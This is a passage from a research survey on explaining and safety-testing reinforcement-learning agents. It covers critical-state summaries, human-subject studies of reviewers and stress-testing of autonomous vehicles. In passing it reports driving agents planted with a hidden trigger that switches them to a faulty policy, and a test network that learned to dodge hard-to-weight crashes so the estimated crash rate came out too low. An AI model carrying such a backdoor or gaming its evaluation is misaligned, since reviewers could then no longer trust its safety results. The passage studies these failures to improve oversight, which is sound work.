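*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment in which a language model described the task instead of the agent. The model had to identify the critical steps in 1,000 recordings of an agent that needed a key. It correctly chose the step where the agent picked up the key, but it missed a state that would be more valuable to find in a safety review, because that state was critical only due to this agent's flaws. The model missed it even though its instructions included the agent's policy.

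Disagreement between methods carries over fully, as with SCRIM and the value gap in the hammer task. The temptation to make up a reason for the agent's choice also carries over.

Methods that choose which moments to show can also leave out bad behaviour. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the highest Q-value minus the lowest, the same difference that Grushin and colleagues use for APE-X agents. This measure has the same weakness here, because a state gets a low score if the agent misjudges the braking vehicle in it. The summary would then show the agent braking correctly elsewhere and omit the state where it is about to crash.

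A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids showing several similar states. Huber and colleagues used it to choose 10 states to represent 1,000 when they tuned their saliency methods. When they required little diversity, the chosen states represented the whole game worse than random ones did. The chosen states were most representative when the diversity requirement was as strict as it could be while still yielding 10 states. Choosing states by importance alone is therefore a poor way to get a representative sample, so a reviewer who wants to know how an agent usually behaves should add some random states.

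The best selection also depends on how the viewer reasons. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, simulated viewers who tried to work out an agent's policy from a summary. Some inferred the agent's goals and others generalised directly from the actions they saw. Each kind of viewer did worse with a summary designed for the other. Testing whether real viewers draw the wrong conclusions requires experiments with people.

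### Explanations as hypotheses to test

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore what an agent might be doing, as long as someone then tests the idea. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one such success, in which saliency maps revealed that an agent that played well was relying on a hint researchers had added to the picture. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the researchers could verify that map only because they had planted the hint themselves.

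Xiong and colleagues give an example from a commercial game, *Naraka: Bladepoint*, involving an error that nobody had planted. Computer-controlled fighters kept attacking twice before a special move when they should have attacked once. TabularSHAP indicated that the fighters skipped the special move because the game listed it as unavailable. This led the developers to a programming error: after an attack, the game failed to register that the fighter was still on the ground. Once they fixed it, the fighters learned the correct sequence, which confirmed the explanation.

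Maier and colleagues want to test explanation methods on harder problems with known answers. They rebuilt the Atari console as software that gradients can flow through, and it matches a reference version exactly on 64 games. Because every part of the console is known, anyone can check whether a method correctly identifies what caused a pixel to change. They have shown that such a test is feasible but have not yet scored any methods. The test also covers only the console, so a method that passes could still fail on an agent's neural network.

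*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests written explanations by turning them into predictions. Its benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 questions about three agents in an open-world game. One agent was trained with a reward for seeking diamonds, one with a reward for hoarding items, and one with a penalty for attacking monsters. A language model reads each explanation and writes five predictions, such as which action the agent will take if the iron is removed from the scene. The benchmark then makes the change, runs the agent and counts how many predictions were right.

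A language model that wrote explanations without any tools scored 0.14 for accuracy. Giving it saliency tools, HIGHLIGHTS and the ability to edit states raised this only to 0.17 or 0.18, and a dashboard of raw results from such tools scored 0.20. FAX, the method Kim and colleagues propose, scored 0.46. It breaks a draft explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the agent, and removes those that fail. When the model reconsidered its draft without running any tests, it scored 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests. All the written explanations scored at least 0.96 for fluency, so fluency was a poor guide to accuracy.

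FAX had some advantage because it checks its claims with the same kind of edits that the benchmark uses to grade them. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with another method that could query the agent as often, and that an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests. Even so, more than half of the predictions drawn from the best explanations were wrong.

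### Explanations that are correct by construction

Several recent methods copy the agent with a simpler model and explain the copy. *ReShap* (2026) measures fidelity as the share of states in which the copy picks the same action as the agent, which differs from the meaning of fidelity used for rankings of steps. A copy with a high score could still fail where it matters most. If 3% of states are critical, it could match the agent in 97% of states and choose a different action in every critical one. *CausalXRL* (2026) acknowledges another limit, which is that its models are meant to match what the agent does, not to recover its internal reasoning.

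Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, avoid the copy by asking the agent directly. Their method works for agents that always choose the same action in the same state, in worlds where a short list of discrete values describes each state. It searches outwards from the state in question:

1. Record the agent's action in the current state.
2. Change one value by one step, for example by moving a taxi one cell, and see what the agent would do. Repeat this for every possible single change.
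3. Wherever the action stays the same, continue the search from there. Wherever it changes, stop.

The connected states with the same action form the *robustness region*. The closest states with a different action are the *minimal counterfactuals*, which show the smallest changes that would make the agent act differently. The search always finds them, because every earlier state on the shortest path to one is closer to the start and so must have the original action.

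Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, the fully trained agent chose to pick up the passenger, and the region contained 3 states that differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. In a state where the taxi had to drive south, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent drove north there, away from the passenger, and its region contained only that state.

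Interpreting the size of a region therefore requires knowing what the agent should do. A region of 3 was a sign of precision for the pickup, but in a simple navigation task Elashkin and Grumberg took a region of 2 as a sign that the agent's decision was fragile. The method also depends on how people divide the state into values, and its results would mean little for an agent that sees raw pixels. It becomes slow when regions are large, although a shortened version stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals.

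Within these limits, the explanation is exactly right about what the agent would do, which none of the saliency methods can guarantee. The explanation doesn't measure how much the action matters, however. A car that never brakes for the vehicle in front would have a large, stable robustness region that covers every distance down to zero. A reviewer who looked only for small regions would miss this fault, but the counterfactuals would show that no change in distance makes the car brake.

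## Experiments on whether people judge agents better

A correct list of critical states makes an agent safer only if somebody draws the right conclusions from it. To test whether people do, experiments measure four outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict the agent, whether they choose the better of two agents, and whether they take control at the right moments. Success on one is little evidence of success on the others. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may find an explanation clear and satisfying but still take the wheel at the wrong time.

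Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticize researchers for routinely skipping tests with people. They add that researchers who do run such tests tend to ask participants about their confidence or understanding, which collects only opinions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of AI-assisted human decisions, also separates ratings of trust from measures of reliance, such as how accurate people's decisions are and how often they switch to the AI's answer.

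### Which errors people notice in Pong

The founding study, by Huang and colleagues, began with 72 online participants and the game of Pong. The team assembled sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each, and divided the participants among six conditions. One group saw a correct set. A second saw a set that left out balls arriving from above. Two groups saw a false alarm, a state that doesn't really matter, which was mild for one group and obvious for the other. A fifth group saw the agent make the wrong move in a critical state. The last group saw no states and only read that the agent wins 95% of the time.

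Participants then decided whether to take control at each of six moments from the game. Before learning anything about the agent, they had agreed that only two of the six were critical.

People who saw the wrong move trusted the agent less than people who saw the correct set, were less willing to deploy it, and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each rating). They also took control more often, even at a moment that was only weakly critical.

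Missing states and false alarms did not significantly lower any ratings. People in these groups took control somewhat more often, but with p = 0.11 this could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that participants gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. Someone who sees an agent return a ball from below may assume it can return one from above.

The study was too small to show that people ignore missing states. If the groups were equal, each had 12 people, so a group comparison would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the share taking control at a given moment rose from about 45% to about 95%. Still, the wrong move had an unmistakable effect with the same number of people, so a missing state is at least much harder to notice than a wrong move.

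Almost half of the participants also took control unnecessarily at a critical moment, even after seeing the agent act correctly in similar states. In Pong this can lose a point at most, but a passenger who takes the wheel from a car that is already braking correctly could cause a crash.

### Two drivers of nearly equal skill

For their main study, Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies in their motorway simulator. The better one crashed once per 700 steps and the worse one once per 640, so in a test drive of 10,000 steps they would crash about 14 and 16 times. Many of these crashes were unavoidable because the car could only steer. The policies differed more in a few simple traffic scenarios that only the better one had learned to handle.

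Each of the 60 participants judged both policies. A third saw ten critical states per policy, a third saw a one-minute drive, and a third saw the policy act in random states. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

People who had seen critical states were more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no such difference. This is the best evidence that a list of critical states helps people decide when to intervene, but it has three weaknesses.

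The statistics probably overstate the strength of this evidence. After adjusting for each person's general caution, the analysis treats the 840 answers (60 people judging two policies in seven situations) as nearly independent. But someone who distrusts the worse policy will tend to say so in all seven situations, so those seven answers contain less information than seven answers from different people.

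The main test also pools the seven situations, so it can show that people took control more often from the worse policy without showing that they did so where it fails. Only the better policy could handle two of the seven situations, and an ideal supervisor would have made the extra interventions only in those two.

People who had seen critical states were less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust. It may be a gain for the better policy, but people were also more willing to leave the worse policy in control.

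The results for participants' stated trust were less clear than those for their behaviour. Participants who had seen critical states tended to favour the better policy on all five rating questions, but the differences in stated trust were not statistically significant. The only significant difference in ratings was in how far participants agreed with the critical states themselves (p = 0.01).

### Noticing what isn't on the list

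Deciding whether to deploy an agent is harder than either of these tasks. Participants in the driving task could compare two policies, but a reviewer often has only one and has to decide whether it is good enough. A car that crashes every 700 steps is not good enough to deploy, even though it is better than one that crashes every 640.

Huang and colleagues reason that a supervisor should leave the agent alone in states that both the supervisor and the agent consider critical, since the supervisor has already approved what it does there, and should take over in states that only the supervisor considers critical. This works if the supervisor can tell which states the agent does not consider critical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this requires people to generalise correctly from the few examples they saw.

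Their selection procedure shows how difficult that is. They recorded 10,000 steps of driving, kept the 1,000 most critical, sorted these into ten clusters and showed the top state from each. If none of the ten pictures shows a car cutting in from the side, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent fails to treat that situation as critical or whether the pictures of it ended up in a cluster with a different top state.

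Reviewers could instead write down the states they consider critical before seeing the agent's list, then look up the agent's score for each. A state missing from the agent's list would then show up as a low score on the reviewer's. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest correcting people's impression of the agent by showing them how it acts in additional states, critical or not. Neither remedy helps with a state that is missing from the agent's list and that the reviewer hasn't thought of. A reviewer's approval before deployment is therefore decent evidence that the agent makes no obvious mistake in the listed states, but poor evidence that the list is complete.

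### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) asked people to choose which of two agents should play Ms. Pac-Man for them, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. The three agents in the study were trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points. Each summary of an agent's play had five 40-step clips. The HIGHLIGHTS method chose clips by the spread of the agent's Q-values, while the comparison summaries used either random clips or the first ones from the recording.

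In the first experiment, with 40 participants, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat the first clips, but it beat random clips significantly only for the medium-difficulty pair. In the second experiment, with 48 participants, it beat random clips overall, multiplying the odds of a correct choice by about 3. If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right about 82% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids similar clips, helped further with the hardest pair, where the weakest agent's summary often included a clip of that agent being eaten.

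When people compared the best agent with the weakest, the clips of opening moves misled many of them because the best agent looked reckless at the start. A developer who demonstrates an agent by running it until the audience has seen enough may mislead the audience in the same way.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In the second experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't know what a summary has left out, so any summary can seem sufficient.

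Participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best agent, possibly because the less trained agents had less accurate Q-values, which made the choice of states worse. If so, the summaries are least useful for less trained agents, which need checking more.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, repeated the comparison with 133 participants and agents based on neural networks. One agent learned from the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Each participant saw either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. The share of correct choices was:

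| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

People who saw random clips without maps did little better than a coin toss. Choosing the clips well improved their judgments significantly. Adding maps to either kind of clip had no significant effect, though the improvement for random clips was close to significant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups in this task, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the improvement from better clips.

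Participants also had to describe each agent's strategy and pick the objects that mattered most to it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved their choice of objects, but the maps didn't. Most people never mentioned the maps when they justified their answers, and some misread them. In pilot tests, a few thought an agent was good because its attention ranged over the whole board, when it had not yet learned what to attend to. In response to these results, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the maps with a breakdown of the agent's expected reward into its sources.

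### Noticing when an update makes an agent worse

Developers who retrain an agent have to decide whether the new version is better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies this decision in an experiment. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, corrected its moves, and received an updated agent. They did this five times. The updates came from a bank of six trained policies, so some made the agent worse, and the researchers warned participants of this possibility.

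One group only read a notice that the agent had changed. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. People who saw the last comparison were significantly better at telling whether an update had helped, particularly when it had done harm. They were also less likely to assume that their feedback had improved the agent.

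Finding the board with the largest difference in score requires a scoring rule that correctly reflects what people want. A developer with such a rule could average both versions' scores over many boards and wouldn't need a person to judge. People are most useful when the scoring rule is wrong or incomplete, as with the self-play drivers that had no incentive to stop at stop signs, but in those cases the method might pick an uninformative board. Selecting situations in which the two versions *act* most differently would avoid this problem, though it would also show some differences that don't matter.

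### Predicting an agent under attack

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 270 participants in nine groups of 30. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Participants saw one of three explanations. The local explanation gave the agent's expected reward and risk in the states with the highest estimated risk. The global explanation was a graph of the agent's overall behaviour, with similar states grouped together. The third, the xSRL explanation, added the reward and risk estimates to the graph.

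Three of the questions had right answers: what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The share of correct answers was:

| Explanation | Unprotected agent | Agent with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48% | 69% |
| Global | 60% | 74% |
| xSRL | 60% | 77% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation works best, but for the unprotected agent it did no better than the graph alone. For protected agents it led by about 10 correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. Their more detailed results for the graph also contain an error, because the three figures for protected agents average 64%, not 74%. The advantage of either graph over the local explanation for unprotected agents is more convincing.

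The graphs also often predicted the agent's action incorrectly. They were right 63% of the time when nobody was attacking the agent, but only 32% to 34% of the time once it had a safety mechanism, so a participant could understand such a graph perfectly and still be wrong about the agent.

Participants also had to say which of two agents was safer, the unprotected one or the one with a safety mechanism. There were three mechanisms, each tested with separate groups:

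| Safety mechanism | Local | Global | xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 77% | 80% | 83% |

Choosing the protected agent should have been fairly easy, because participants had already watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded. Yet 18 of the 30 people who saw local explanations of AdvExRL chose the unprotected agent. AdvExRL was the mechanism that kept the agent safest in the researchers' own tests. Of the three kinds of explanation, the local one is most like a list of critical states, since it shows the agent only at its riskiest moments. Perhaps those moments made a safe agent look dangerous, although local explanations worked well for RRL-MF.

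Confidence was misleading here too. The group that did worst gave high confidence ratings 53% of the time. The xSRL group for SQRL did so 44% of the time, though it chose correctly 83% of the time.

### Working out what an agent wants

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal, and several experiments test whether people notice which goal it is pursuing. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023) trained one agent to eat food in a small version of Pac-Man and another to hunt the ghost. Their method, SSX, groups states that the agent tends to move between. It then picks out *strategic states*, which lie on many of the likely routes from one group to another, such as the doors in a building with four rooms.

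The 37 responses came from people with technical backgrounds, and the team removed five that looked like duplicates. Participants answered ten questions with SSX and ten with a display of decision rules, choosing between "eat", "hunt" and "unclear". They were right significantly more often with SSX (p = 0.01). They found more than 25% of the rule displays and less than 5% of the SSX explanations unclear, which may explain much of the difference in accuracy.

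A strategic state isn't necessarily critical. Walking past a door does little harm if the agent can turn around, while a slippery tile beside a hole may not be on any important route. SSX may therefore help a reviewer notice that an agent is hunting when it should be eating, but it isn't designed to find the states where a mistake would do serious harm.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used a task much closer to a safety review. The researchers built driving agents that behaved normally until a hidden trigger, such as being in a certain lane near another car, switched them to a faulty policy. Participants had to find the trigger. Eight people could query the agent's behaviour with a tool called ASQ-IT, and five watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries. The query tool let people search for the trigger, while fixed clips can reveal it only if one of them includes it.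 With 13 participants, the study is better suited to showing how people search than to measuring how often they succeed.

Other recent studies also ask people questions that have right answers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and asked them to identify what had caused an agent to fail. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation, so each person's answers can be compared. They also mark explanations that seem made up. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) studies teams of agents and counts correct predictions separately from ratings of the explanation. People predicted better with its explanations, probably because the explanations distinguished what was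 certain to happen from what was only possible.

### Preferring an explanation

Cheng and colleagues' survey for StateMask, the method that finds important steps by randomising all the others, measured only preference. They recruited a convenience sample of 41 people, 29% of them experts in explainable reinforcement learning. Participants watched videos of a simulated football game in which four methods had highlighted the critical steps, and chose the method that best matched their intuition. StateMask received 71% of the votes when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% when it was weaker, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

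Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps people understand the agent better. The survey can't show this, because nobody had to predict anything or find a fault. Matching intuition could even be a bad sign. People expect the moment of the kick to matter, but a weak agent may lose because of something odd it does five seconds earlier. Most viewers would then think a method was wrong if it correctly identified the earlier moment, and would vote for one that always highlighted the kick.

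### Professionals who have to decide

Most of these participants were online workers or students. Huang and colleagues assume that the person supervising an agent knows the task well. That may be true of a factory engineer, but it is hard to test with people who have just read the rules of a driving game. Experts might notice missing states more easily, or they might trust their own judgement so much that the list makes no difference.

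Trials with professionals exist in intensive care, but they test single recommendations rather than lists of critical states. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning system that suggests doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used its suggestions in 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the system agreed with human doctors and others because it agreed with them on only one of the two doses.

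*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) studied physicians in a simulated ward. For six patients, they examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and prescribed the next hour of treatment, while an experimenter played the nurse. They received AI recommendations that the researchers had designed to be safe or unsafe. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with those labels 93% of the time. Planting known errors lets researchers measure whether people intervene correctly, which the driving study could only do indirectly. Researchers could test critical states the same way, by removing a state from the list or inserting a wrong action and checking whether an experienced operator refuses to approve the agent.

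Deciding what counts as an error would be harder. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) points out that sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer, and that such a system is meant to improve on what doctors already do, so a recommendation that surprises a doctor may be a mistake or an improvement. Reviewers of critical states face the same difficulty when an agent performs well but treats strange states as critical. Huang and colleagues suspect that such an agent hasn't understood its task and will fail in situations outside its training, but they leave the question open.

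## Searching for rare failures before deployment

A program that runs the agent in a simulator and counts its crashes avoids some of the problems with human reviewers, such as giving the agent the benefit of the doubt. Safety margins estimate how much harm a lapse would do at a given moment, but a decision to deploy also depends on how often the agent will fail. A good agent fails so rarely that counting failures takes too long. Testers therefore concentrate on the states where a crash is most likely, and their results depend on having found those states.

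### How many miles a crash rate takes

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The precision of a measured crash rate depends on the number of crashes, not directly on the number of miles. To estimate the rate to within a fraction δ, with 95% confidence, testers need about

(1.96 / δ)² crashes.

Estimating the crash rate to a precision of 10% requires 384 crashes. If the car crashes once per million miles, testers need to drive about 384 million miles. Those miles also have to be independent and representative, so repeating the same quiet route doesn't help.

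It is easier to show that a failure rate is below some limit than to estimate the rate itself. About 3 million miles without a crash are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a car crashes less than once per million miles. The required distance grows as the limit falls, which makes this test impractical for deaths. American traffic has 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing that a car's rate is below that would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars at 25 miles per hour.

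### Making crashes common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* fills the tests with dangerous situations and corrects for this afterwards. If P(x) is the probability of a situation x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the tests, each crash counts with the weight

W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose each run covers one mile, and testers concentrate on critical states so that one in 100 runs ends in a crash instead of one in a million. In the best case, every crash has the same weight, which here is 0.0001. Testers still need about 380 crashes, but they get them in about 38,000 runs. The estimate is 380 × 0.0001 / 38,000, or one crash per million miles. In practice, the weights vary, and a few crashes with large weights can dominate the result, so testers need more runs.

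The method works only if q(x) is above zero wherever a real crash is possible. Suppose 60% of real crashes happen when another car cuts in and 40% happen at roadworks, but the simulator has no roadworks. If the true rate is 1 crash per million miles, the estimate settles at 0.6, and more runs only narrow the confidence interval around this wrong figure.

Including roadworks very rarely is hardly better. If a crash at roadworks occurs once in ten million runs, a test of 38,000 runs has a 99.6% chance of missing it and producing an estimate of about 0.6 crashes per million miles. If the test does include one such crash, with a weight of 4, the estimate rises above 100. The average over many such tests is correct, but almost every individual test underestimates the crash rate.

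### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An agent that rarely fails provides few examples of the conditions under which it fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, therefore used data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They recorded the starting conditions of training episodes and whether each episode ended in failure. They then trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x and the stage of training.

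This method identifies critical starting conditions rather than critical moments. In one task, a simulated car drove on a track whose shape varied, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a simulated humanoid started in a random standing pose and had to avoid falling.

To find a failure, the software draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it accepts each starting condition x with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted risk, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If the predictions are correct, the square root minimises the variance of the estimate, because chance still affects each episode after it starts. It also makes the sampling less extreme, so a starting condition with a predicted risk of 4% is tested 20 times as often as one with a risk of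 0.01%, rather than 400 times.

The table shows how many episodes each task required. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents.

| Goal | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure | Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Failure predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

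For the humanoid, random testing would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, more than the agent was trained on. The estimates in the lower half of the table only had to be within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% confidence. Uesato and colleagues checked them by running the agents normally for 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. This strong check is possible only where simulation takes little compute.

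Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it couldn't rank those 36. Testing with the predictor led to the choice of an agent at least three times as reliable.

A simpler method, which repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, often worked well too. It found no failures for one humanoid agent because the agent had learned to handle those conditions, though it still failed from others.

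The predictor has a similar weakness, since it relies on the finished agent failing in roughly the same ways as its predecessors. If late training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may assign it a low risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing, but random tests are also unlikely to find a very rare failure.

### The most likely route to a failure

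*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft, looking for near mid-air collisions. A search program controls the system's surroundings, which for a car might include sensor noise and the movements of pedestrians. As *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem, the program has to

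maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E,

where the actions a belong to the surroundings and E is the set of failures. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because the logarithm of the probability is a sum over steps, so each step can have its own reward. Three independent disturbances with probability 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.001. If they are enough to cause a crash, the program should prefer them to a single freak event with probability 0.0001.

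Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely failure, without anyone choosing critical states in advance. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box that returns only how likely the latest events were and whether a failure has occurred. Any failure the search finds is real, at least in the simulator, and developers can replay it. It is harder to check that no likelier failure exists. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered likelier failures than an older search method, so the older method had not found the most likely one.

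The search can also miss failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a program rewarded for likely events may learn to produce ordinary traffic and never reach a failure. Designers often prevent this with hints, such as a reward for reducing the distance between the car and a pedestrian. Go-Explore, which returns to rarely visited states, found failures without such hints in scenarios where other methods found none. Testers should therefore check that the program can find a planted failure before they treat an empty search as evidence of safety.

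Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Developers can use it to check whether an update has introduced a new weakness, although it doesn't estimate how often that weakness would cause an accident.

### Labels from people

Standard adaptive stress testing needs a probability for each action the surrounding vehicles take. These probabilities are hard to supply when the actions are high-level choices, like changing lanes, that depend on one another. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell replaced the probabilities with a reward for reaching critical states. They tested a driving policy on a simulated three-lane motorway, where the search program controlled the eight nearest vehicles.

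One version of the reward used the value gap. Du and Driggs-Campbell explain why this can mislead the search. For example, a car following another at a safe distance, with vehicles on both sides, may have only one good action, holding its speed. The value gap is then large even though the car is in no particular danger.

For the other version, people labelled recorded states as dangerous or not, and a neural network was trained to predict their labels. When the network's predictions were uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the vehicle ahead. A baseline used only that distance.

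Du and Driggs-Campbell checked the results with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving that doesn't depend on the labels. In one of two traffic set-ups, the median share of unsafe steps in the failures was 32% with the human labels, compared with 21% with the distance baseline. With the value gap, the share was only slightly higher than the baseline.

This is decent evidence that people's labels identify danger better than the agent's Q-values do. But a crash preceded by more unsafe driving isn't necessarily more likely, and the search can't produce a crash rate without probabilities. The network also learned from what people recognised as dangerous, so it may steer the search away from failures that nobody expects. Du and Driggs-Campbell don't report how many people labelled the states.

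### Training the traffic on critical moments

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learned adversary with importance sampling. They trained the surrounding traffic instead of the car under test. Most of the surrounding vehicles behave like drivers in recorded data from Michigan, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in.

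In their theory, a state is uncritical if

v(s) = q(s, a) for every action a,

where v is the expected result from the state and q is the expected result after a particular action. The actions here belong to the other vehicles, and the result is whether the tested car crashes. A state is therefore critical when the traffic's choice matters, which is different from the car's own choice mattering. In practice, Feng and colleagues use a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second.

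Training then skips the uncritical states, as in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. If every action in a state leads to the same expected result, the network can't learn from that state which action to choose, and training on it only adds noise that averages zero. Feng and colleagues prove that removing these states leaves the average learning signal unchanged. Under a further assumption, which is most plausible early in training, the variance of the signal also falls at least in proportion to the share of states removed.

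To test whether training only on critical steps helps, researchers trained networks to cause as many crashes as possible. About 99.3% of steps were uncritical. A network trained on all the steps made no progress, while one trained only on the critical steps learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle moved into the car's path. Skipping the 28 steps in between made it easier for the network to learn how the two moves were connected.

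The full testing method weights each crash by how much likelier the simulation made it. If real drivers cut in that closely once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulated vehicle does so once in 10, the hostile move multiplies the crash's weight by 0.001. The table shows the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
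| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 |
| Motorway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

For the first setting, Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million episodes of ordinary simulated traffic. The rates, types and severity of crashes agreed within the precision of the tests. However, at 1.58 crashes per 10 million episodes, this benchmark contained only about 37 crashes, so it could reveal a large error in the overall rate but not a moderate error for one unusual type of crash.

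The track results are less impressive than they look. A real car drove around a real track, but the vehicles it reacted to were virtual, and the researchers simplified the traffic models to keep the number of laps manageable. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests didn't show whether its sensors would have detected them. Nobody could drive a real car through 25 million ordinary tests to check the results.

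In one unsuccessful version, the network learned to avoid some of the crashes that the test should have counted. The reward penalised crashes with large weights to keep the variance low. When the network collected its own training data, it could reduce the penalty by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate. Crashes became more common during training, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues corrected this by collecting the data with a fixed policy that gave the hostile move a 1% probability. They could detect the error because they had a benchmark, which might not exist for a much safer car.

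The tests also covered only part of what a car encounters on the road. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides the driving environment into six layers, and they varied two of them, road geometry and moving objects. They left weather and temporary changes to the road, which would include roadworks, for later work, so q(x) is zero for any crash that depends on either.

### A driving test for driverless cars

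Even a simulator that includes every kind of situation will produce the wrong crash rate if the situations occur in the wrong proportions. Yan, Zou and colleagues therefore trained simulated traffic to reproduce both ordinary driving and dangerous events accurately (*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, 2023). Many of the same researchers then built a fuller test, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with a rate of 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records.

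The first part of the assessment resembles a human driving test. Its 14 known scenarios cover types that make up 71.5% of crashes in the urban setting the researchers chose. For the cut-in scenario, they analysed 11,701 real examples and sorted possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They excluded cases that required harder braking than any human driver had managed, so that unavoidable crashes wouldn't count against the car. They took more cases from the high-risk group than from the easier ones.

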